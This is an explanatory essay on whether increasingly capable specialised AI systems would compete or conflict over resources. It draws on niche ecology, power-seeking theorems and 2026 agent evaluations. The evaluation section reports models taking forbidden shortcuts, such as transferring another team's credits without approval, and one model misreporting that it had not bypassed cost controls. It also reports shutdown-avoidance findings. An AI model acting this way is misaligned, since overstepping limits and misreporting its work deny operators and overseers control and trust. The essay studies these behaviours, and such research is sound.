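# Whether specialised AI systems compete for the same resources as they become more capable

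## What it means for AI systems to share a niche or a resource

A specialised AI system does one kind of work. For example, a coding assistant writes and corrects computer programs, while a delivery-route planner decides which van visits which address, and in what order. The two serve different customers and use different data, and a firm could run modest versions of both without either interfering with the other. Whether that would remain true if the systems became much more capable depends more on their inputs than on their tasks. Evidence on this question comes from fields including decision theory, ecology, the economics of firms and experiments with artificial agents.

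A modest coding assistant needs example programs to learn from, some computing power, and permission to read and edit a programmer's files. A modest route planner also needs some computing power, along with maps, traffic records and a list of orders. If both became far more capable, their needs would overlap more. An assistant that builds and maintains whole software products would need machines to test them on, money for paid services, and accounts on other companies' systems. A planner in charge of a national delivery network could use computing power to simulate thousands of schedules, money to hire vans at short notice, and authority to reassign drivers. The two would still rely mainly on different data, but both would have uses for computing power, the electricity to run it, money, and permission to act.

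### Niches, resources and levers

A *resource* is anything a system uses to reach its ends, such as data, computing power, money or permission to act. The word *niche* comes from ecology, where biologists long disputed its meaning. In *A gentle depilation of the niche* (1981), Hurlbert collected 26 definitions and comments by other biologists, one of whom thought it good practice to avoid the term. Hurlbert proposed defining a niche as the set of resources used by an individual, a species or any other group. On this view, an organism's effects on its surroundings result from its niche but are not part of it.

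It is useful to define an AI system's niche as the tasks it performs and the resources it uses to perform them. Two coding assistants from rival companies share both tasks and resources, so they may compete for customers and computing power at the same time. A coding assistant and a route planner share no tasks, so they can compete only for resources.

Some resources are useful for only a few purposes. Records of traffic in Lyon, for example, help with deliveries in Lyon and little else. A *lever*, such as computing power, money or access rights, is a resource that is useful for many different purposes. The distinction is one of degree, but it matters because when systems with unrelated jobs need the same resource, it is most likely to be a lever. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different ultimate goals tend to seek the same means, is largely about levers.

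A *specialist* has a narrow niche and a *generalist* has a broad one. A system can specialise in its tasks and still depend on the same general-purpose inputs as other systems.

### What grows, and who competes

In the evidence, "scale" can mean several different changes. A model may have more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It may plan further ahead, so that its choices depend on consequences a year away instead of an hour away. Or its owner may give it more money or hardware.

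Each of these can happen without the others. A system that plans five years ahead has uses for depots and charging points that one planning only for tomorrow morning does not, even if its model is no larger. A larger coding model typically uses more computing power for each step, yet it may plan no further than the next function. An old, small planner copied onto a thousand machines takes up more hardware without getting better at planning. So a finding that agents with longer horizons gather more resources is only weak evidence about what larger language models do, and a finding about richer firms is even weaker evidence.

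It also matters whether the competitors are developers, users or the AI systems themselves. Developers compete when they bid for the same shipment of chips, even if their products serve different purposes. Users compete when they send large jobs to the same cloud service at the same time. An AI system competes only when its own actions claim the resource, such as when an agent rents servers or reserves time on a shared machine.

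Hurlbert's definition applies to any group, so one can describe the niche of a system, a developer or a user in the same terms, but the results may differ. A company that operates both the coding assistant and the route planner may find that the two products need the same machines. It can divide the machines through an internal budget, in which case the systems overlap heavily without any competition between companies. Companies may also compete intensely for chips while the systems that run on those chips take no action against one another.

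### Measuring overlap and breadth

Ecologists measure overlap by comparing the proportions in which two species use a list of resources. Krebs (2021), in *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences*, sets out an index that the ecologist Eric Pianka first used in 1973. Let p be the share of one system's total use that goes to a given resource, and q the other system's share for the same resource. Multiply p by q for each resource, add up the products, and divide by a term that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

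Overlap = Σpq ÷ √(Σp² × Σq²)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all resources on the list". The index is 0 when the systems have no resource in common and 1 when they use every resource in the same proportions.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Each resource is measured as a share of what the system's operator spends on inputs, which makes the resources comparable. In the order code data, computing power and route data, the coding assistant starts with shares of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the planner with (0, 0.2, 0.8). Computing power is the only resource both use, so the top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each system's squared shares sum to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the bottom is also 0.68 and the overlap is about 0.06. If the shares later become (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0, 0.7, 0.3), the top rises to 0.49, the bottom falls to 0.58, and the overlap is about 0.84.

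Published values for animals cover a similar range. *The food web in a subterranean ecosystem is driven by intraguild predation* (Parimuchová, Petráková Dušátková and colleagues, 2021) used DNA from the guts of five small predators in a Slovak cave to identify what each had eaten. Pianka's index was 0.129 for a mite and a beetle, and 0.846 for the same mite and a spider.

*Niche breadth* concerns one system at a time. The measure that the biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1968 is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

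Breadth = 1 ÷ Σp²

A system that uses a single resource scores 1, and a system that uses n resources equally scores n. Krebs calculates the breadth of the whiptail lizard's diet, which includes 19 categories of food but relies heavily on termites, insect larvae and beetles. The result is 5.8, roughly what it would be if the lizard ate six foods in equal amounts. Many studies rescale the measure to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by one less than the total number of categories, which gives the lizard about 0.27.

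The invented example shows that overlap can rise without niches becoming broader. The table adds a further stage, in which computing power accounts for 80 per cent of each system's spending.

| Stage | Coding assistant | Route planner | Overlap | Breadth of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.06 | 1.47 |
| Later | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.72 |
| Later still | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.47 |

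Breadth ends at its starting level, while overlap rises from almost nothing to almost complete. Both systems are still specialists by the formula, but they now specialise in the same input. Evidence that capable systems use a wider range of resources is therefore different from evidence that their needs converge.

Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent of a market, for which the index is 2,600. American competition authorities generally regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. With shares written as fractions, the index is 0.26 and its reciprocal is about 3.8, so the market is about as concentrated as one with just under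 four equal firms. *We are the champions*, a study of how often the same teams win sporting titles, notes that the index is equivalent to ecology's Simpson index. Levins's breadth is the reciprocal of this kind of sum, but it describes how one user's demand is spread over many resources, while the Herfindahl index describes how one market is divided among many firms. Both measures are relevant to AI systems, since a system may depend on few inputs and a few companies may control each of them.

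These measures depend heavily on how the researcher lists the resources. Krebs warns that comparisons can mislead when an ecologist lumps together resources that the animals treat as distinct. Suppose the coding assistant runs on graphics processors and the planner on ordinary ones. Splitting "computing power" into two entries then lowers the overlap from 0.84 to zero. Adding an entry for electricity restores some overlap, because both kinds of processor need it.

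A deeper difficulty is that the formula assumes more of one resource can make up for less of another. AI systems often need their inputs together. A planner with ample traffic records, for example, still cannot work without a processor. *Multispecies Niche Overlap* (Kent, Powell and Sherry, 2026) acknowledges the same problem for plants, which need light, nitrogen and phosphorus together, and concedes that measures of this type generally cannot combine such needs. For AI systems, a single overlap figure is therefore best treated as a rough description, and it is often more useful to ask which input runs short first.

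### From overlap to competition, and from competition to conflict

Two systems *compete* when one's use of a limited resource leaves less for the other, whether or not either intends it. The University of Michigan's *Competition and Resource Scarcity* (2008), a set of lecture notes, states that populations compete for a resource only if it limits at least one of them. The University of Texas' *Interspecific Competition* ties the intensity of competition to the ratio of demand to supply.

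Pianka's index contains neither quantity. It uses proportions, so it stays the same if both systems grow a thousandfold and keep dividing their resource use in the same way. Suppose a data centre offers 300 units of computing power. If each system uses 10 units of resources in all, then under the invented shares for the "later" stage each needs 7 units of computing power. Together they need 14 of the 300, so neither runs short despite an overlap of 0.84. If each system instead uses 1,000 units in the proportions of the "early" stage, each needs 200 units of computing power. Together they need 400, which is more than the data centre offers, even though their overlap is only 0.06. If the operator expands the data centre to 500 units, the shortage disappears but the overlap does not change.

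Some resources do not run down with use. Two systems can learn from copies of the same code data without leaving less for each other. Systems compete for data only when somebody restricts access to it, for example by selling an exclusive licence.

After decades of trying to infer competition from niche overlap, ecologists became cautious about doing so. Abrams (1980), in *Some Comments on Measuring Niche Overlap*, argued that neither overlap nor the indices that measure it can give the intensity of competition. High overlap may mean that there is enough for everyone, or that strong competition has not yet driven the species apart, according to the Ecological Society of America's *Niche Overlap*, a guide to software for such studies. Low overlap does not rule out competition either, since species may have separated because they competed in the past. Overlap also changes with circumstances.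 Davis, Forsyth and colleagues (2015), in *Interspecific and Geographic Variation in the Diets of Sympatric Carnivores*, compared the droppings of wild dogs and foxes across nine regions of the Australian state of Victoria and found that dietary overlap ranged from low to nearly complete, depending on the region.

According to Kent and colleagues, overlap in the use of a resource points to ongoing competition only after researchers have shown that the resource is limiting and that going without it does real damage. The equivalent for two AI systems would be to show that computing power is scarce, that a system with less of it performs worse, and that both systems draw on the same supply.

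*Conflict* goes beyond competition. It means taking wasteful or damaging action against a rival, such as attack, sabotage or blocking, instead of agreeing on a division. In the data centre with 300 units and demand for 400, each system could accept 150. The planner's operator could sell some of its allotment. The planner could also do its heavy work overnight and leave the day to the programmers, which suits computing power because using it tonight doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply. In each case the systems compete, and at least one gets less than it could have used, but they don't fight. They would be in conflict if one filled the queue with dummy jobs to keep the other out, or corrupted the other's files.

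Biologists make a related distinction between exploitative competition, in which one animal eats what another would have eaten, and interference competition, in which animals act on each other directly. Interference is not quite the same as conflict, since ecologists count defending a territory as interference even where a settled boundary spares both neighbours a fight. According to the University of Texas text, natural selection favours interference only where the animals could already overlap in their use of something limited. AI systems might clash for other reasons, such as directly opposed goals, but a conflict over resources likewise requires a limited resource that both could use.

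The argument that growing capability will bring specialised AI systems into conflict over resources is thus a chain, and evidence for one link does not establish the next:

1. Systems with different goals have a use for the same levers.
2. Greater capability widens the range of resources that each system uses, or shifts its use towards those levers.
3. The systems draw on the same actual supply of chips, electricity, money or access, and that supply is limited.
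4. The systems do not separate by moving to different resources, places or times, and competitive exclusion, in which one rival displaces the other entirely, has not already ended the contest.
5. Demand exceeds capacity often enough, and by enough, to matter.
6. The systems, or the people behind them, act against each other when they could have divided the resource or traded.

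## Why systems with different goals may want the same resources

Instrumental convergence is the main reason to expect that systems with different *terminal goals* (the things they want for their own sake) will find the same resources useful. Here, an AI system "wants" something if it reliably chooses actions that bring that thing about.

### The argument and the conditions it needs

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to protect the system from harm and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

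The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book. He held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system's intelligence reveals little about its goals. But he argued that some means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These means include survival, self-improvement, better technology and resources. Bostrom thought that even a system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of π would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, an example the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow discusses in *Instrumental Divergence*.

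The π calculator meets three conditions that a weak or narrow system may not. It plans far enough ahead to gather resources now and use them later. Its goal is open-ended, so there are always more digits to compute. It can also use extra general resources, such as processors, to make progress, whereas a simple route planner that runs one fixed calculation each morning would leave a second processor idle. Gallow gives an example of a goal that is not open-ended, delivering a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, where hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

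Greater capability can give a system foresight and the ability to use general resources, but it does not by itself make the system's goal open-ended. A system whose goal is to fetch milk still only has to fetch milk, however capable it becomes. Some commercial goals, such as delivering today's parcels, have an end point, while others, such as continually cutting delivery costs, do not.

### A theorem about keeping options open

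Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a *Markov decision process*, a simple model of an agent making choices over time. At each step, the world is in one of a fixed number of states, and the agent picks an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action.

A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.5, for example, a reward one step away counts half as much as the same reward now. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *optimal value* of a state is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from there by following any policy.

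Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average over many reward functions:

POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (optimal value − present reward)

The formula subtracts the present reward because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The remaining total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front converts it into something like an average reward per step.

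Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to one room, and the right corridor leads to a choice of three. The agent stays permanently in the room it enters. Only the rooms carry rewards, and each reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

The left corridor leads to one room, so the agent gets that room's reward, which is 0.5 on average. The right corridor leads to three rooms, and the agent can choose the one with the highest reward. The highest of n such random rewards averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three rooms. The formula gives the same two values for the POWER of the corridors. Going right is optimal whenever the highest of the four rewards is on the right. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

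The tendency holds even when the rewards are not evenly spread. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the left room's reward with that of one of the right rooms makes right the better choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right, so left cannot be the better choice for a majority of reward functions. Four different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The highest is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18.

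The general theorem relies on the same kind of symmetry. It requires that the futures open to the agent on the right "contain a copy" of those on the left, meaning that swapping the labels of pairs of states can turn every left-hand future into a right-hand one. It also requires that the agent can enter each region only by choosing it at the fork. Under these conditions, for any reward function and any discount rate, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states make right optimal as make left optimal. A similar result holds for POWER.

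Turner and colleagues also prove a version of their result for agents that optimise only their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to avoid states they can never leave, and these models often represent shutdown as such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour keeping the player alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

The fork also shows how the conditions on foresight and ability work. Suppose the corridors carry random rewards too. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the two corridors and ignores the rooms, so it goes right half the time. At γ = 0.5 it goes right about 68 per cent of the time, and at γ = 0.9 almost 75 per cent, with very little increase if it looks further ahead.

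Ability has a larger effect than foresight in this example. A far-sighted agent that could open only one of the three doors on the right would gain nothing by going there, so it would go right half the time. If it could open nine doors there, it would go right 90 per cent of the time. If the same holds for real systems, a planner's demand for computing power may depend less on how many years ahead it looks than on how many different things it can do with that power.

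### From options to resources

The theorem is about options, and resources do not appear in it. Turner and colleagues offer the step from one to the other as a conjecture: that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They add that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Their model contains one agent, no stock that runs down and no rival, so it cannot show that two systems will compete. (Later work has defined POWER for two agents.)

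The theorem also applies only to optimal policies. Trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, although Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. Even for optimal agents, seeking POWER is not always the best choice under most goals. POWER is an average across reward functions, so large gains under a few of them can raise it, and the paper includes an environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions.

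An earlier model deals with resources directly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to formalise Omohundro's argument. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides the universe into regions, and a single decision-maker allocates resources among them to maximise their total value, as it judges value. Resources spent in a region may yield new ones. The decision-maker is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to do so if it expects to gain more by using the resources elsewhere.

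This is closer to competition, because the resources are limited and a gain for one region can mean a loss for another. But there is still only one decision-maker, so no one else is trying to get the same resources.

### Whether agents will pursue what would be useful to them

Gallow objects that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time and might fail. The same applies at the fork. If going right reduces the agent's reward by 0.25, it is optimal for only about half of reward functions. If it reduces the reward by 0.5, the share falls to about 27 per cent.

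Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring resources will have little downside for a superintelligent system. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires. When he samples desires at random and asks which choices they would make rational, he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving present desires, and favouring choices that allow more choices later. He finds no such bias towards acquiring resources.

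Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, probably gives the best reply. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose one position offers every lottery that another does, with room to improve on each of them in every direction. Any agent that maximises expected satisfaction, and is not indifferent between all outcomes, will choose the first position and accept at least a small loss or risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power could improve an agent's position in this way, though he concedes that this is a considerable idealisation.

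Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than it may appear. Tarsney's result applies when an agent gains something and gives up nothing, and he accepts that real choices are rarely like this. A route planner with access to servers that would otherwise sit idle overnight is fairly close to such a case. If it had to postpone deliveries to pay for the servers, Gallow's point about trade-offs would apply.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose, which limits his own approach. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A *veto* lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and each of the others at 1 expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost, so it prefers the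 veto. If it instead values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost, so it prefers the boost. Which option counts as more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

Tarsney replies that the ranking matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which almost any goal would favour. That doesn't help much with specialised systems, because they work among many other systems and organisations. Tarsney thinks that in such a world instrumental convergence may reveal relatively little about how agents behave.

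It seems more useful to drop the assumption that a system's goals are unknown. The operator of a route planner knows roughly what it is for and can ask whether more computing power would improve its routes. The answer would apply only to that system, but it would not depend on what tends to be useful for randomly chosen goals.

Two agents can both seek power in Tarsney's sense without being rivals. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings, but would each give way to anyone who suggested something else, so each has complete power over the order. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. Computing capacity is more likely to be rivalrous than the pizza order, because two jobs cannot use the same capacity at once.

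Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a stronger claim, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity must therefore show that they would lack such scruples or override them.

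Systems can compete for resources even if they pursue them only modestly. If the supply of processor time is limited, a system that buys some with its operator's permission leaves less for others. Thorstad does not object to modest pursuit of this kind, so much of his case does not count against the weaker claim that systems will seek resources in this way. But two of his objections concern the method of counting reward functions, and these apply to the weaker claim too.

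Thorstad raises what he calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. So either designers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that accepting it means abandoning the counting argument.

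How useful extra resources are to a system depends on how many of the results it cares about would change. A thousand extra processors allow an enormous number of new configurations, but a system that only has to fetch milk has no reason to prefer any of them.

Thorstad's other objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could describe a version of him with those values swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Similarly, AI developers do not pick reward functions by shuffling numbers. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad makes the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the systems.

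Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad thinks this claim needs its own argument. Whether training produces systems that seek resources in practice is partly an empirical question, and researchers had begun to measure it by 2026.

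### Tests on language models

Many experiments on "power-seeking" do not measure the pursuit of resources. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, researchers often test instead whether a model evades human control, for example by overwriting a shutdown command or altering the board to cheat at chess. Two studies from 2026 include resources more directly.

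*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven language models administer a Linux computer in a sealed test environment. Each run consisted of ten consecutive tasks, with up to 25 turns per task. The instructions varied in whether they threatened the model with termination for poor results and whether they warned that somebody would review its approach for shortcuts. Each model had ten runs in each of the four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

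Another language model then judged whether the system had acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. After correction for the judge's errors, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. The highest figure, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is partly due to confusion, because the model often started the next task in the queue before receiving instructions for it.

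For resource acquisition alone, which included hoarding and unnecessary data collection, the average before correction was 0.87 per cent. The researchers also gave the share of tasks that five of the models completed, which is a rough measure of their ability at this kind of work:

| Model | Tasks completed, range across conditions | Resource acquisition, average before correction |
|---|---|---|
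| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20–38% | 3.7% |

These results show no sign that stronger models acquire more resources. GPT-5 mini, one of the weaker models, had the highest rate. However, the numbers are small, and the five models come from four developers and differ in many ways besides ability.

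Task length may matter more. Across all the models, power-seeking of any kind appeared in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. The pattern was clear within only two models, and confusion may explain it in one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Azarm and colleagues caution that even their longest runs may be too short for instrumental convergence to emerge.

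*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could submit a job for graphics processors under an account with a larger quota than its own. Each task had eight versions, and each model ran every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. The researchers identified shortcuts mainly from the final state of the computer, so the results depend little on a judge's interpretation.

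The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 per cent of its runs and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Here too, ability is a poor predictor, since the two Gemini models had similar rates despite their difference in size, and some of the strongest models in the test had the lowest rates.

The models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs in the standard version, and in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the official procedure. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

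The best evidence that usefulness matters comes from two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut. The models took it in about 8 per cent of runs when it helped with the task and in less than 1 per cent when it did not. This is what one would expect if the models treat the shortcut as a means to an end, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that their results do not confirm instrumental convergence as a general thesis.

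In one budget case, a service was 500 credits short and the official route was blocked. GLM-5.1 transferred the credits from another team and said that finance would sort out the accounts later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The study also bears on one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and took its refusal as a sign that such systems understand more than their literal instructions. In some of the runs that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined, however, models misreported what they had done. For example, after modifying the cost controls, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had avoided bypassing them. A model's answer about what it would do is therefore weak evidence of how it will act.

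Low rates in these tests are compatible with Omohundro's thesis, since he predicted that the drives would appear unless somebody counteracted them, and developers train their models to respect limits. The low rates could also mean that such drives are weak or absent. Separating these explanations would require comparing models that differ in capability but have had the same safety training, which neither study did.

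Azarm and colleagues counted only what a model took beyond the needs of its task, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues looked for particular shortcuts. Neither study set out to measure how much a model would use if its operator let it have as much as it found useful, which further limits what they show about competition over resources. A route planner might book a thousand servers with its operator's approval and need all of them for its schedules. This would not count as power-seeking under Azarm and colleagues' definition, but it could still leave the coding assistant short of computing power.

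## Simulations of two agents with unrelated goals

The theorem about POWER describes a single agent, so it doesn't show whether one agent's pursuit of options leaves another worse off. Alex Turner, who led the work on the theorem, expected that it usually would. His *catastrophic convergence conjecture* holds that if an AI system's goals are not aligned with human interests, the best way to achieve those goals will tend to be catastrophic for people, because it involves gaining power. He defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want.

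Turner reasons that control over the future is useful for most goals, and that most goals include no concern for other agents. Beyond some point, one agent can gain control only by taking it from another. Agents can therefore compete without being hostile, even when they have the same goal. For example, two agents that are each rewarded for drinking coffee have the same reward function but still compete for the coffee.

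The conjecture is about people losing power to AI, but the same reasoning would apply to two specialised AI systems. Researchers can separately test the conjecture's two claims, that one agent gains power at another's expense and that this effect grows as agents become more advanced.

### When one player's gain is another's loss

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended POWER to games with several players. In these games all players act once, at the same time. Chance gives each player a goal, and a player's strategy specifies what it does for each goal it might have. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect if it chose the best action for its goal, averaged over its possible goals, while the other players' strategies stay fixed:

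POWER of a player = average over its goals of (highest expected reward, given the others' strategies)

Their result concerns *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. In such a game the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

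The most a player could get is at least as much as it actually gets. The actual amounts add up to c, so the maximum amounts add up to at least c. The two totals are equal only if every player is already doing as well as it can.

In an invented example, two systems share 10 units of computing power, and each aims only to get as many units as possible. Each makes either a modest or a full request. If the requests match, each system gets 5 units. If they differ, the system that made the full request gets 8 units and the other gets 2.

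| Requests | Units received | POWER of each | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modest | 5 and 5 | 8 and 8 | 16 |
| One full, one modest | 8 and 2 | 8 and 5 | 13 |
| Both full | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 |

When both requests are modest, either system could get 8 units by switching to a full request. Total POWER is therefore 16, although there are only 10 units to share. If one system switches, its POWER stays at 8, but the other's falls from 8 to 5. Once both have switched, neither can do better, and total POWER is 10.

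Stavrianos suggests that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them, which would match the idea that agents compete for resources only once they are advanced enough. But in the example, computing power is no scarcer at the end than at the beginning. Each system still receives 5 units, and only the chance to profit from the other's mistake has disappeared.

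Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher commenting on the post, found it odd that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, since nobody is better off for it. He proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that this would hide the fact that better players are harder to exploit. Turner had expected total POWER to stay constant and was surprised when Stavrianos formulated the theorem.

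Players in a constant-sum game have opposed interests by definition, which is a more serious limit for the present question. Systems with unrelated jobs seldom have opposed interests. A coding assistant that finishes its work early does not delay a delivery system's parcels, and if the data centre has idle machines, both systems can use more of them. midco and TurnTrout suspected that a player who gains POWER tends to reduce other players' POWER in other games too, but Stavrianos confirmed in the comments that they had proved only limiting cases.

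### Two agents on a grid

Unrelated goals lie between identical goals and opposed ones. In *Instrumental convergence* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (username simonsdsuo) simulated this case at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded.

In their experiments, two agents move around a grid of cells. At each step both agents move at the same time, each to a neighbouring cell or not at all. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI. A *joint position* records where both of them are. The procedure has four steps:

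1. The researchers draw a reward function for each agent. It gives every joint position a random reward between 0 and 1, and the two agents' rewards are independent of each other.
2. H learns the best policy for its own rewards while A moves at random.
3. The researchers freeze H's policy, and A learns the best policy against it.
4. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and calculate each agent's POWER at every joint position, based on the future reward it collects from there on average.

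The order of learning reflects the assumption that a powerful AI learns so much faster than a person that the person's behaviour barely changes while the AI learns. H's POWER therefore measures how well H's old policies perform after A has adapted to them. The single-agent definition of Turner and colleagues instead assumes that the agent always follows its best policy.

The researchers then correlated the two agents' POWER across all joint positions. The correlation can range from 1, where the two rise and fall together in exact proportion, to −1, where one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. A negative correlation indicates that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

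The first simulation used a grid of 3 × 3 cells. The two agents, H and A, could occupy the same cell, so there were 81 joint positions and neither agent could obstruct the other. An agent has the most moves available in the centre and the fewest in a corner. H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. A also had the most POWER when it was in the centre, but H's position made almost no difference to A's POWER. The correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, even though their goals were unrelated.

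Giving both agents the same reward function raised the correlation to 1. Harris and Suo also tried mixtures, in which the agents had identical goals in some draws and independent goals in the rest. The correlation reached zero when the goals were identical in about a fifth of the draws. They call the negative correlation between agents with independent goals "instrumental misalignment by default".

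### Longer horizons in a maze

Agents that plan further ahead might compete more. In an earlier experiment with one agent in a maze, Harris found that a short-sighted agent had about equally high POWER at every junction, because it could use only the nearest cells. A far-sighted agent had the most POWER in a few cells near the middle of the maze, from which it could reach everything else. If far-sighted agents all benefit from the same few places, they may compete for them. Harris thought the result hinted at this, but that he couldn't draw a firm conclusion from an experiment with only one agent.

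Harris and simonsdsuo then put both agents in the 31-cell maze. They compared a discount rate of γ = 0.1, at which a reward two steps away counts for a hundredth of an immediate one, with γ = 0.99, at which a reward ten steps away still counts for about 90 per cent. They also compared letting the agents share a cell, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions, with forbidding it, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 and allows one agent to block the other.

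| Rule of movement | Short horizon (γ = 0.1) | Long horizon (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, but a longer horizon never made it more negative. When the agents could share a cell, the longer horizon weakened the correlation from −0.54 to −0.32. When they could not, it was about −0.45 at both horizons. Preventing the agents from sharing a cell therefore weakened the negative correlation for short-sighted agents but strengthened it for far-sighted ones.

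For short-sighted agents, the explanation is that both did better apart when they could not pass through each other. Harris and Suo compare two joint positions in which H is in the same cell. In one, A is next to H in a corridor. In the other, A is further away at a junction, where it has more moves. When the agents could pass through each other, H's POWER was higher with A in the corridor, at 0.680 against 0.653. When they could not, it was lower, at 0.640 against 0.651, because A stood in H's way. Being adjacent reduced A's POWER too, so the agents had a shared interest in staying apart, which partly offset the negative correlation.

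Far-sighted agents could benefit from blocking. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and A could trap H there by standing at the entrance. A's POWER was highest, and H's was low, when H was in the corridor and A was close enough to cut it off. While trying different discount rates, the researchers noticed that this pattern appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. They had not expected such a sharp change and did not publish the data for the intermediate rates.

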